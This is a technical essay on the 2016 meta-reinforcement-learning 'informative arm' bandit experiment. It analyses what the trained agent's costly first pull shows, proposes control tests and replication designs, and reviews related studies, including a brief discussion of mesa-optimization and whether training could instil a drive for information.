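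The agent could not adapt its first pull to the episode. Before that pull, the network always has a freshly reset memory, no previous action or reward, and a pull number of 1. Its weights are frozen, so these identical inputs always produce the same probabilities for the first pull. The best possible policy needs only a strong link from "pull 1" to arm 11 and a link from each payout to its target. A network that made a careful comparison every time would behave the same way.

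### In what sense the agent loses anything

Wang and colleagues describe the agent as paying an immediate cost. That is a fair description of the task. With the 2016 discount of 0.8, the value of each opening splits into the expected reward of the first pull and the value of the best play afterwards. (Figures here and below without a named source are calculations from the published payoffs.)

$$\text{arm 11: } 0.55 + 11.81 = 12.36 \qquad \text{ordinary arm: } 1.40 + 8.60 = 10.00$$

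Pulling arm 11 first lowers the first term, the reward from that pull, by 0.85 and raises the second term by 3.21. Training maximized the sum of the two terms, which the pull raises by 2.36.

It is harder to tell whether the agent "knows" about the loss. Neither of the network's outputs contains the average payouts of 0.55 and 1.40, and the critic's estimate, which should end up near 12.36, doesn't separate immediate reward from later reward.

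The network might still hold the two averages in its hidden state. Researchers usually look for such a quantity by training a decoder, a second model that tries to predict it from the hidden state. That can't work on the first pull of the published task, because the hidden state is the same in every episode and the decoder has no variation to learn from. So claiming that the agent knowingly accepted a loss goes beyond what the experiment measured.

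### Tests that would separate the readings

Most of the obvious tests need a newly trained agent. If an experimenter lowers arm 11's payouts for the already trained 2016 network, the network gets no information about the change until it has pulled the arm, so it will pull arm 11 first whether or not it weighs the reward it gives up. A test of the first pull needs a network that receives an input showing what has changed and has had enough varied training to learn what that input means.

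The table gives the expected first pull for three kinds of agent, assuming that each has been told about the change.

| Change | Fixed opening move | Weighs cost against use | Drive for information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 11's payout points to a random arm | Arm 11 | Ordinary arm | Ordinary arm, unless any unpredictable payout attracts it |
| An input names the target in advance | Arm 11 | Target | Target |
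| The episode has only one pull | Arm 11 | Ordinary arm | Arm 11 |
| Arm 11 costs more than its information is worth | Arm 11 | Ordinary arm | Arm 11, at least up to some higher cost |
| The informative arm moves, and a cue marks it | Position 11 | Marked arm | Marked arm |

No single row distinguishes all three agents, but naming the target and cutting the episode to one pull together do. A fixed opener pulls arm 11 in both cases. An agent that weighs the reward it gives up against the usefulness of the information pulls it in neither. An agent with a drive for information pulls it in the one-pull episode, where it still has something to learn, but not when it already knows the target.

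Scrambling the message is the only change that also lets the experimenter learn something about the frozen 2016 network. Its first pull won't change, but its later pulls will show how much it relies on the message. If it stays on the indicated arm whatever that arm pays, it will average 6.15. If it leaves the arm after a reward of 1 and searches the others, it will average 8.55. Training gives little evidence of which it will do, because the message was always correct.

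Starting a fresh episode with the pull-number input set to 5, to signal the last pull, would not be a reliable way to run the one-pull test. In training, that number always came with a previous action and reward, which a fresh episode lacks. The combination would be new to the network, so its response would be hard to interpret.

Moving the informative arm only partly tests why the agent pulls it. An agent that follows the cue could still be using a slightly more general fixed opening move, pulling the marked arm first in every episode regardless of how much reward it gives up.

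Lowering arm 11's average payout can show how much the agent overvalues information, as well as whether it does. The measure is the gap between the average payout at which the agent stops pulling the arm and the one at which it should stop. With the 2016 discount, the break-even average is −5, so an agent that keeps pulling the arm down to −7 loses as much as 2 points of return by doing so.

There is a catch in all of this. If training includes one-pull episodes with a cue, reward will teach the agent to pull an ordinary arm when it sees the cue, and the correct response may be just another learned habit. Better evidence comes from combinations that the agent has never met. Suppose an input gives arm 11's average payout and another gives the probability that its message is true. Over five pulls, without discounting, the agent should open with arm 11 in the first two of these cases and not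 in the third:

| Average payout of arm 11 | Message is true | Arm 11 first | Searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | Always | 15.0 | 11.0 |
| 0.55 | Half the time | 13.9 | 11.0 |
| −5 | Half the time | 8.3 | 11.0 |

An experimenter could train the agent on a wide range of costs with a reliable message, and on a wide range of reliabilities at the published cost, and save combinations of high cost and low reliability for the test. An agent with separate rules for cost and reliability would open with arm 11 in the test, because neither the high cost nor the low reliability rules it out alone. An agent that combines the two would search the other arms instead. It might combine them by simple addition, without anything that looks like deliberation, but weighing a cost against a benefit requires nothing more on this task.

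### What researchers have tested so far

Wang and colleagues ran none of these tests on the informative-arm task. The closest test in their paper was removing the reward input. They report doing this for the two independent arms, where they say performance fell to chance "on all bandit tasks", and again for the mirrored arms and the two-stage task. They don't mention it when describing the informative-arm task. "All bandit tasks" may include that task, but they give no separate result for it.

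The effect would depend on whether the reward input was removed before or after training. A trained network would still pull arm 11 first, because there is no reward to withhold before the first pull, but it would then be unable to tell which arm to pull next. A network trained without the input from the start could never use the information from arm 11. Its best policy would be to stay on the ordinary arms and collect 7.0, so it should not learn to open with arm 11. Training a network this way would be a good direct check of the modest reading. Another check is to retrain with a discount factor below about 0.22, where later rewards count for so little that training should favour opening with an ordinary arm.

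Kuo and colleagues ran two experiments that come closer to the stronger readings. One uses the Tiger task, a standard problem in which an agent faces two doors. One door hides a treasure with a reward of 10, and the other hides a tiger with a penalty of 100. The agent can also take a penalty of 1 to listen for a hint about where the tiger is.

Opening the door more likely to be safe has a positive expected reward only if the agent is more than about 91% sure. If the tiger stays put and hints are right 80% of the time, the agent needs two more hints for one door than for the other. At 70%, it needs three more. The best number of hints to request therefore depends on what the agent has heard so far, so no fixed sequence of moves can be optimal. RL² agents came close to the best possible return in the easier versions, so they had learned something about when to stop requesting hints. This is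 better evidence that they were sensitive to the usefulness of information than the first pull of the 11-armed task can provide. However, the penalty for requesting a hint never changed, so the agents could have learned a cut-off without weighing that penalty against the usefulness of another hint.

Kuo and colleagues then took agents trained on a moving tiger with 70% reliable hints and tested them, without further training, on 80% reliable hints. RL² agents averaged −25.6. Agents that had also learned to predict their observations and rewards averaged −15.9, which was close to optimal. The RL² agents seem to have learned a way of gathering information that suited one level of reliability. We can't tell from the scores whether they listened too often or opened doors at the wrong time, and a count of the listens would have been more useful.

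The other experiment tests how well the agent's interpretation of the informative arm's payout generalizes. Kuo and colleagues trained agents on their version of the 11-armed task with only arms 1 to 5 as targets, then trained them further on a version with targets 6 to 10. The predictive agents adapted much faster than the RL² agents, but they still needed new training. An agent that had learned the rule "multiply the payout by ten" would have needed none.

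The 2016 network could hardly have learned that rule, because the one-hot code gives every payout its own input slot. If a payout of 0.7 never occurs in training, training never adjusts the weights from that slot to select arm 7. The network learns something closer to ten memorized pairs of payout and arm than to the rule itself.

Rentschler and Roberts, who approached the question from the training side, define exploration as choosing actions "with the aim of acquiring information", but they measure it mainly by total reward, which can't show what the agent was aiming for. The same problem affects their ablations, from which they conclude that exploration disappears when tasks don't repeat. In their most extreme bandit setting, every bandit lasts one pull, so any policy must score about the same as random play. The near-zero score there doesn't show that the agent had stopped looking for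 information.

On the bandits, the agent kept exploring even without credit for later pulls. This result carried over only partly to a grid world, where an agent has to find a goal and avoid holes over repeated attempts. Removing credit for later attempts cut the score there from 0.67 to 0.41, still well above random play, which scores 0. An agent can evidently seem to explore for the sake of later reward when nothing in its training rewarded that, so exploration by itself is poor evidence that the agent weighs later reward against immediate reward.

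### The dispute over "spontaneous" learning algorithms

The same gap between behaviour and mechanism led to an argument on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss AI safety. A widely read post there discussed the DeepMind team's 2018 paper on the prefrontal cortex, which used the same kind of agent. The post's author described the results as learning algorithms emerging spontaneously inside a trained network, and saw them as evidence about mesa-optimization, the possibility that training produces a system which itself searches for ways to meet some objective.

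One critic objected that this was basic reinforcement-learning theory. In a bandit the agent can't see which arm is best, so any good policy has to depend on what happened earlier in the episode. If training finds a good policy, that policy will look like learning. The critic accepted calling it a learning algorithm, but didn't think anyone should change their mind because of it. The critic also argued that good behaviour in the training environment couldn't show that a network was searching, since it might have memorized what to do.

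Another participant distinguished between finding out which familiar task one is facing and acquiring a new ability. Bandits are an example of the first, and the 11-armed task is about as pure a case as possible, because it has only ten versions and the agent can identify which one it has with a single pull of the informative arm.

The critic was right about history, but some of the argument that followed is less secure for arm 11 because it assumes that training will find a near-optimal policy. The critic granted that reinforcement learning often fails and needs heavy tuning, but thought bandits were so simple that success was unsurprising. Norman and Clune's sure-arm bandit is also simple, yet four of their five RL² agents never left the sure arm. Success on the 11-armed task is therefore some evidence about training, though not necessarily about search.

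The post's author replied that the researchers themselves had gone further, and quoted a passage about a network's dynamics implementing a learning algorithm "entirely separate" from the one that trained it. The author credited the passage to OpenAI, but it comes from *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, as does the experiment that the author then described as evidence of look-ahead planning. The old confusion between the two 2016 papers affected the argument here, because Wang and colleagues were more cautious about that experiment than the post's author was.

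In the two-stage task, a first choice usually leads to one of two states and occasionally to the other, and one state gives a reward far more often than the other. Suppose the agent gets a reward in the state that its choice rarely leads to. A simple learner repeats the choice because a reward followed it, while a planner switches because the other choice leads to that state more often. The trained agent switched. Wang and colleagues point out that a system without any planning can produce the same pattern if it represents its situation in the right way, and they suspect that their network worked like this. They make no separate claim about what produces the first pull of arm 11, which needs a much less complex mechanism.

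In a further reply in the wider discussion, a commenter defended the researchers on different grounds. Someone had suggested that the networks might only be tracking the winning arm, which would take a single neuron. The commenter replied that the networks learn to approximate Bayesian inference, with a hidden state that keeps the statistics an ideal reasoner would need. Researchers have tested this claim about how the networks work.

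### How close the networks come to Bayesian inference

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, compared recurrent networks with the best possible (Bayes-optimal) strategy on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits. They trained ten networks per task and averaged over 500 episodes of 20 steps each. After training, the networks' predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from the optimal strategy's, and separate training runs converged on the same behaviour.

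The researchers also compared the internal states of the networks and the Bayes-optimal agent. One machine can simulate another if every state of the second can be consistently translated into a state of the first that leads to the same behavior. The researchers trained a translator in each direction and measured how much information was lost. The Bayes-optimal agent simulated the networks very well, but the networks didn't always simulate it accurately.

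Mikulik and colleagues think the networks keep more information than they need. An ideal reasoner is in the same state after heads, tails, heads as after tails, heads, heads, because only the counts matter. A network may represent the two sequences with different states, since nothing in training rewards it for merging them. Being able to read a belief out of a network also doesn't show that the network uses it. Even untrained networks scored well on part of the comparison, probably because a large random network gives almost every history its own state, and a good enough translator can then recover anything from it.

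Kuo and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 on a wider set of tasks, including their version of the 11-armed one. On the two-armed bandits, RL² played almost optimally but had untidy internal states, much as Mikulik and colleagues had found. On the 11-armed task, the error in translating from the ideal beliefs to the network's states was 0.51 for RL² and 0.02 for the predictive agents. But these RL² agents hadn't mastered the task, so we can't infer from their error what a successful network, such as the 2016 agent, computes.

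The 11-armed task is also a poor test of Bayesian inference. An ideal reasoner following the informed plan is either completely ignorant of the target or certain of it, so a table with ten entries can reproduce its beliefs perfectly. In a two-armed bandit with random rewards, by contrast, an agent has to combine many noisy results, and a crude rule will earn less reward.

The evidence on Bayes-optimality does offer a prediction about the strongest reading. A Bayes-optimal agent values information only for the reward it leads to, and will give up immediate reward for it only up to that amount. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes such agents as neutral to risk and to ambiguity, meaning they care only about the expected return and act in new situations as if they knew how uncertain things were. Getting agents that responded to their own lack of knowledge required changing the training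 procedure. If ordinary meta-training works as the theory says, it should produce agents that value information for the reward it leads to, but not for its own sake.

The theory covers only the distribution of tasks that the agent trained on. On the published 11-armed task, which has one payoff scheme and one episode length, a fixed opening move is Bayes-optimal. Mikulik and colleagues add that the network must be able to represent the best policy and that training must reach it. They expect that one or both of these conditions may fail in more complex settings.

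### From one pull to a drive for information

The experiment can look like an early sign of something worrying in more capable AI systems, namely a habit of gathering information that nobody asked for. The argument would run as follows:

1. Reward alone taught an agent to perform a costly act of information-gathering.
2. Many of the tasks on which people train AI systems reward such acts.
3. Training on many such tasks will therefore produce a general drive for information.

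The opening premise is true of this agent, though other agents trained on reward alone have learned to avoid exploring.

The next premise is plausible, since hardly any realistic task gives an agent all the information it needs at the start. But these tasks usually also penalize gathering too much information, so they reward an agent for gathering it when it is useful, not for always gathering it. In the Tiger task, for example, an agent that listens forever loses 1 at every step and never gets the treasure.

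The argument is weakest at its conclusion, which holds only if many particular habits merge into one disposition and that disposition persists where information no longer leads to reward. The 2016 paper offers some evidence about the merging, though not from the informative-arm task. Wang and colleagues trained agents on one kind of two-armed bandit, with either mirrored or independent arms, and tested them on others.

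Training on any of the mirrored bandits hurt performance on the independent ones, probably because the agents explored too little. Suppose the arm that an agent has tried gives a reward 70% of the time. If the agent relies on the mirror rule, it will treat the other arm as a 30% arm and have no reason to try it. But if the arms are independent, the other arm has a 30% chance of being better. Exploring too little is the opposite of a drive for information. Wang and colleagues didn't measure this directly, since they report regret and not how often the agents tried each arm. Conversely, agents trained on independent arms did worse on every mirrored bandit than agents that had learned the mirror rule.

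Skills did transfer within the mirrored family. Agents trained on arms that gave a reward 25% and 75% of the time matched or slightly outperformed agents trained on a harder 40% and 60% version when both were tested on that version. Training on the harder version transferred poorly to the rest. The agents carried over an assumption about how the arms were related, which improved their performance where it was true and hurt it elsewhere.

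Each of those agents had trained on a single narrow family of tasks, so the results can't rule out that a much broader mixture would produce something more general. Wang and colleagues expected that more varied training might lead to more explicit planning, and cited earlier work in which recurrent networks trained on random mazes learned to approximate a planning method. But an agent that plans better should also be better at recognizing when information is worthless, so broader training seems at least as likely to produce an agent that weighs the value of information as one with a drive to seek it.

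An agent could more realistically develop something like a drive if information were nearly always useful during training. Suppose 5% of episodes on the 11-armed task have one pull and the rest have five, and an input tells the agent which kind it is in. An agent that always opens with arm 11 loses an average of 0.85 points in each short episode. Averaged over all episodes, that is about 0.04 points out of 19.6, or roughly 0.2%. Training would discourage the habit only weakly and could easily leave it in place. The agent would then pull arm 11 even in short episodes, where it can't use the information, because doing so had so rarely reduced its reward during training.

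Pulling arm 11 first in every episode may be good judgement if the agent can't tell the episodes apart. Without the input that distinguishes them, and without discounting, it is the best policy unless more than about 79% of episodes have only one pull. An observer who watched the short episodes would see the agent repeatedly give up reward for information it could never use. So anyone looking for a drive to seek information needs to check first that the agent could have known the information was useless, and then how often that had mattered in training.

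## Checking how widely the result has been repeated

Testing why an agent pulls arm 11 makes sense only if other teams can train an agent that pulls it. We can't tell this from the 2016 paper's citation count, because a paper can cite it just for the training method without using the informative arm.

A direct repeat is an independent study that trains a recurrent agent on the same 11-armed task and reports the outcome. Successful repeats of other tasks from the 2016 papers show that the training method works for other teams, but not that it teaches an agent to give up reward for information. Studies that give a similar task to a different kind of agent, such as a language model, show how that agent behaves but don't test the 2016 result. Where no source is named below, expected payoffs, probabilities and thresholds are calculated from the published payoffs.

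### No direct repeat found, and one close variant

A short search in late 2026 found no direct repeat of the experiment. It covered web results, the documentation of several public code repositories, a package of bandit environments, and a related master's thesis. It didn't systematically cover preprints, workshop papers or other theses, so it may have missed a repeat.

The original team doesn't seem to have returned to the task either. Wang and colleagues' 2018 paper on the prefrontal cortex, in *Nature Neuroscience*, is the most likely place to find it. The paper opens with two-armed bandits, whose details come from the 2016 paper, and continues with six simulations of experiments on animals and people. Neither the main text nor the methods section includes an informative arm.

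One of the six raises nearly the same question. Its safe arm always gives a reward of 1, and its risky arm gives a reward of 4 with a probability of either 12.5% or 50%, depending on the episode. The agent must pull each arm five times before making 20 free choices, so it gets most of the information before its first choice. But suppose the two probabilities are equally likely and the risky arm has given a reward once in its five forced pulls, which happens in about a quarter of episodes. The expected reward from another risky pull is then about 0.95, compared with 1 from the safe arm, so a far-sighted agent would give up 0.05 to learn more. Wang and colleagues used the simulation to study dopamine and didn't analyse this choice.

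A year after the first paper, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2017) listed "informative choices" among the kinds of task structure that a learned algorithm can use. The list appears in their slides for a conference talk, *Multiple scales of task and reward-based learning*. The slides on bandits cover independent arms, mirrored arms, and bandits that reappear with a recognizable label.

The closest study to a direct repeat is by Kuo and colleagues (2025). Their RL² agents reproduced half of the 2016 result, in that they opened with arm 11 but did not consistently use its payout. Over the six pulls in this version, that opening would beat searching from the start only if the agents acted on the payout in at least a fifth of episodes and searched in the rest.

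Kuo and colleagues weren't trying to match the original settings, so it would be too harsh to call this a failed repeat, but it is still a reason for caution. Their version made the information more valuable, so less valuable information can't explain the weaker result. Something about how the network received or learned the message must have mattered, and the 2016 paper doesn't show how sensitive its result was to such choices.

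### What the public code contains

People often rebuild an experiment without writing a paper about it, so public code is worth checking. An environment in a repository counts as a repeat only if someone has also trained an agent on it and reported what happened.

An early version is Juliani's *Meta-RL* (2017), which appeared about two months after the 2016 paper. By the end of 2024 it had 402 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and users had made 109 copies of it. Its documentation lists independent bandits, dependent bandits and restless bandits (whose reward probabilities drift), along with two tasks of Juliani's own in which colours show where the reward is. The documentation doesn't mention an informative arm or give results for any of the tasks.

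The word "dependent" is ambiguous, because Wang and colleagues used the heading "Bandits with dependent arms" for both the mirrored arms and the informative arm. The bandit notebook in the repository, *Meta Reinforcement Learning with A3C*, begins with a class called `dependent_bandit` that has two arms, which fits the mirrored task. A further search could start with the notebook's other environment classes and Juliani's blog post explaining the experiments. Running the notebook today would take some work, because it relies on a part of TensorFlow that later versions dropped.

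Lange's *'Minimal' Actor-Critic Pipeline for Memory-Based Meta-Learning* is more recent, written in PyTorch, and intended for others to extend. It trains an LSTM agent on bandits whose arms either give a reward or don't. Its description refers to "RL^2 by Wang et al. (2016)", which again mixes up the two 2016 papers.

Ready-made bandit environments don't help much. *Bandit Environments*, a package for the OpenAI Gym toolkit that its owner archived in 2023, contains eight bandits with two or ten arms, and none of the arms is informative. But its format would suit the 11-armed task, because each bandit consists of a list of payout probabilities and a list of rewards. Setting every probability to 1 and redrawing the rewards before each episode would be enough. With the target at arm 2, the rewards would be 1, 5, eight more 1s and 0.2.

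Writing the environment therefore takes an afternoon at most, so its difficulty can't explain the lack of repeats. More likely, researchers haven't repeated the experiment because the task looks solved. The 2016 paper shows a clean result on a tiny problem, and a confirmation would have been hard to publish.

### Repeats of other tasks

Michaël Trazzi and Yasmine Hamdani did the most careful replication of another task, the two-stage decision task. They rebuilt both published versions, from 2016 and 2018, and report their main comparison for the 2018 version. Their repository, *two-step-task*, includes code, notebooks and trained models.

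| | Wang and colleagues, 2018 | Trazzi and Hamdani |
|---|---|---|
| Random seeds | 8 | 8 |
| Training episodes per seed | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Choices per episode | 100 | 100 |
| Test episodes, with weights frozen | 300 | 300 |

The replication team's agents closely matched the published behaviour, including the switch to the other first choice after an unexpected reward. The team used the paper's hyperparameters but doubled the training because most seeds seemed to need about 20,000 episodes.

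In their first attempt, they gave the network the actions and rewards from both stages of each choice. This was a reasonable reading of the method, but the network learned much more slowly than in the paper. Giving it only the first-stage action and the second-stage reward fixed the problem. A small ambiguity about the inputs made a large difference even though the published methods for that task were fairly full, and the informative-arm experiment has a much shorter description.

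Trazzi and Hamdani built on Juliani's code and replaced the bandits with their own task. Their result is independent of DeepMind's code, but repositories that share a training loop would share any bugs in it. A later project built on Juliani's code would therefore add less evidence than one written from scratch.

The original team also repeated one of its own experiments. In 2016, 26% of 100 runs with the simpler network reached top performance on the visual version of Harlow's task. In 2018, Wang and colleagues trained 50 networks on a slightly shorter version, using hyperparameters from the earlier paper, and 28% succeeded. The similar rates suggest that the low success rate is a stable property of the method on that task. The successful networks learned at very different speeds. After rising above chance, they took between 1,500 and 82,760 more episodes to reach their best performance,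 with a median of 4,875.

The same paper shows how easily a write-up can hide such failures. When explaining why they didn't calculate sample sizes in advance, Wang and colleagues write that "all networks were able to be trained to full performance". That claim can't include the 36 networks that fell short on Harlow's task.

These repeats, and the recurrent agents that Mikulik's and Lidayan's teams trained on ordinary bandits, leave little doubt that the method works. The repeats provide almost no evidence about giving up reward for information, because the agent in these two tasks doesn't have to. In Harlow's task, one of two images always brings a reward and the other a penalty, so choosing either reveals which is which. In the 2018 two-stage task, one state gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the agent has to work out which is which. An outcome in either state shifts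 the odds by a factor of nine, so the agent learns equally much from both and can always make the choice that looks best without losing information.

### A navigation agent that looks for information

Some studies explore the idea of an informative arm with other agents. In the master's thesis *Monitoring Information States of a Meta Reinforcement Learning Agent during Environment Navigation* (Radboud University, 2023), Corrado set out to observe how an agent moves from a state of low information to one of high information. The thesis builds on a theory of how animals navigate. In its main example, an animal has learned from earlier mazes that stepping on a star-shaped platform in the centre reveals which arm holds food, so in a new maze it goes to the platform first.

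The platform serves the same purpose as arm 11, but Corrado's agent differs from the 2016 agent. It uses variBAD, which trains a recurrent network to model the task's rewards and transitions and to keep an explicit estimate of which task it is in. Training on reward alone doesn't include that modelling step. In this respect, Corrado's agent is closer to the predictive agents of Kuo and colleagues than to their RL² agents.

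### Language models that follow a prescribed algorithm

Arumugam and Griffiths gave language models a task much closer to the 2016 one, Russo and Van Roy's revealing-action bandit with ten ordinary actions. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

Their information-directed agent divides the work of each decision among several calls to the model:

1. One call keeps a written summary of what the agent knows and updates it after every pull.
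2. For each of the eleven actions, another call estimates the expected regret.
3. For each action, a further call estimates how many bits of information it would give about the best action.
4. Ordinary code puts these 22 numbers into the information-directed sampling formula and chooses the action.

Over 10 trials, this agent followed the best strategy exactly, choosing the revealing action first and the winning action from then on. A second agent, in which the language model carried out Thompson sampling, never found that strategy. Arumugam and Griffiths plot the regret as curves but give no totals. On average, an agent that always begins with the revealing action should have a total regret of about 0.85, and one that searches the ten actions one by one should have 4.5.

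Arumugam and Griffiths chose a formula that gives weight to information, so the agent didn't learn to seek it. Their instructions for estimating information also included a reminder that "sub-optimal or incorrect actions can be informative". The model supplied the estimates, which didn't need to be accurate. With exact values, the revealing action scores 0.22 and an ordinary action 1.73, where lower is better. The model could underestimate the information from the revealing action more than sevenfold and the agent would still choose it.

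The revealing action also does not reduce the average reward, so a purely greedy agent with the right beliefs would make the same first pull. The result therefore shows only that a language model can follow a rule that assigns value to information.

A second experiment in the same paper does require the agent to give up a small chance of immediate success to learn more. The agent has eight attempts to open a lock with a three-digit code and no repeated digits. After entering each digit, it learns whether that digit is in the right place, in the wrong place or absent. Suppose the first attempt shows that the first digit is right and the other two are absent. Seven digits remain for two places, so 42 codes are possible. Thompson sampling always enters a possible code, so its next attempt tests two new digits and opens the lock with probability 1/42. Entering three new digits tests one more,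 but can't open the lock because it leaves out the digit known to be right. The information-directed agent could make such attempts, and it found the code sooner than the Thompson-sampling agent because it tested unknown digits faster.

The approach depends on how well the model can carry out each step. With GPT-4o, the Thompson-sampling agent struggled on a task about swimming upstream through three connected states, where the outcome of each move is partly random. The agent matched the conventional algorithm when Arumugam and Griffiths switched to o1-mini, a reasoning model, but failed again when they added a fourth state. Success with an informative arm that is always right may therefore not carry over to one that is sometimes wrong.

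### Language models trained by reward

In the 2016 experiment, any exploration had to come from training on reward. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the same condition to language models in *When Greedy Wins*, using bandits without an informative arm. They trained two small models, the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5, on bandits with five independent arms. Each round of training used 64 new bandits with 50 pulls each. Before every pull, the model received each arm's pull count and average payout, then reasoned in writing and named its choice.

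They compared three reward signals for reinforcement learning. The first was the arm's own payout. The second replaced the payout with a score based on regret, which removes the luck of a single pull:

$$\tilde r_t = \frac{\mu_{a_t} - \min_i \mu_i}{\mu^{*} - \min_i \mu_i}$$

Here μ is an arm's true average payout, so the best arm scores 1 and the worst scores 0. The third signal gave the model 1 when its choice matched UCB's and 0 otherwise. For comparison, the team trained models to copy 32,000 worked examples of UCB's choices.

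The trained models did about as well as UCB and Thompson sampling, even on runs six times as long as those in training. But when Chen and colleagues looked at the individual pulls, they found that much of the improvement came from better exploitation. The trained models were more likely than the untrained ones to abandon the best arm early and never return to it. Even the models rewarded only for matching UCB often became greedier than UCB, dropping an arm after a few poor payouts, and outscored it as a result.

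This fits Norman and Clune's finding that training on total reward can discourage exploration, though in a milder form, since these models still explored enough to do well on average. The effect of the same habit on the 11-armed task is less clear. Dropping arm 11 after one low payout is right, because a second pull gives no new information, so a greedy habit would hurt only if it kept the model from trying arm 11 at all.

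The third reward signal, which gave the most consistent results on ordinary bandits, would be a poor choice for the 11-armed task. Standard UCB uses all five pulls on untried arms, so a model that matched it perfectly would learn to ignore what arm 11 reveals. The first two signals would favour the informed plan, because both reward the four later pulls of the target.

The limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 in which a language model learned from reward alone to give up a known amount of expected reward for information in a bandit, but it didn't cover the literature from those years systematically. The closest trained agents are probably those of Russo, Welch and Pacchiano, though they weren't scored on payouts. The language models in both bandit studies date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 would do.

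### A repeat worth running

A good repeat would begin with the published task and settings, including the one-hot reward code and the falling entropy weight. It would test at least three training lengths, such as 20,000, 100,000 and 400,000 episodes, each with a matching entropy schedule. Because learning speeds vary widely on Harlow's task, it would also save the full learning curves so that readers can tell a slow run from a stuck one.

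One hundred seeds per condition would be a sensible number. Eight, as in the two-stage task, are too few to establish reliability, because a method that works only 69% of the time would still succeed on all eight in about one attempt out of twenty. With 100 seeds, even a method that works 97% of the time would succeed on all of them only about that often. If about half the runs succeed, 100 seeds would estimate the success rate to within roughly ten percentage points.

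The main result should be the share of all runs that succeed, under a definition fixed in advance. A run could reasonably count as a success if the agent opens with arm 11 in at least 95% of test episodes and pulls the target arm on all four later pulls in at least 95%. The report should give both percentages for every seed, since the agents of Kuo and colleagues opened with arm 11 but did not reliably use the information. A second set of 100 runs that changes only the reward encoding, from one-hot to a plain number, would show whether the encoding explains that difference.

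The next step is to vary how much reward the agent gives up by pulling arm 11, by adding or subtracting a constant from every payout of that arm and training new networks at each level. The table gives the relevant values with the 2016 discount. The last two columns show how often the agent must pull the target identified by arm 11 on its later pulls for opening with arm 11 to earn more than the alternative, assuming it pulls another ordinary arm the rest of the time.

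| Average payout of arm 11 | Reward given up on the first pull | Advantage of the informed plan over searching | Reliability needed to beat random ordinary arms | Reliability needed to beat skilled search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0 | 6.4 | 10% | 32% |
| 0.55 (published) | 0.85 | 5.55 | 19% | 41% |
| −1 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 35% | 58% |
| −3 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 57% | 79% |
| −5 | 6.4 | 0 | 78% | 100% |
| −7 | 8.4 | −2.0 | 99% | Never |

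If training always found the best policy, nearly all runs would open with arm 11 down to an average payout just above −5, and almost none would below it. The reliability columns suggest that the share will start falling at payouts well above −5. At −3, the informed plan is still clearly better than searching, but an agent would have to hit the target on more than half of its later pulls for opening with arm 11 to beat even random play. The gap between the payout where runs start to fail and the break-even point at −5 would measure how much training difficulty, rather than the payouts themselves, limits this kind of learning. Results close to −5 will probably differ from seed to seed, as they did near the boundary that Lange and Sprekeler studied, so extra seeds there would be useful.

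Each network in this sweep trains with one fixed amount of reward given up by pulling the informative arm, so the sweep measures which strategies training can produce. Testing whether a single agent weighs that loss within an episode requires the control tests in which the agent receives an input indicating what has changed.

If the informative arm can move to any of the eleven positions, the target can be in any of the other ten, so the payout should be one tenth of the target's position number, from 0.1 to 1.1. The average payout then varies slightly, from 0.55 when the informative arm is in position 11 to 0.65 when it is in position 1, and the reward code needs a slot for 1.1. An additional input marks the informative arm in each episode. Of the 110 combinations of informative position and target position, the experimenter could hold out 11 for testing, one for each informative position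 and each with a different target. An agent that has learned to pull the marked arm and follow its payout should do as well on these as on the rest, whereas one that has memorized whole combinations should do worse.

A single desktop computer could handle all of this. Six prices with 100 seeds each, at 100,000 episodes per run, come to 300 million pulls by a network with about 14,400 weights. The experimenter should publish the environment, the training code with exact library versions, the list of seeds, and a log of every test pull from every run, including failed ones.
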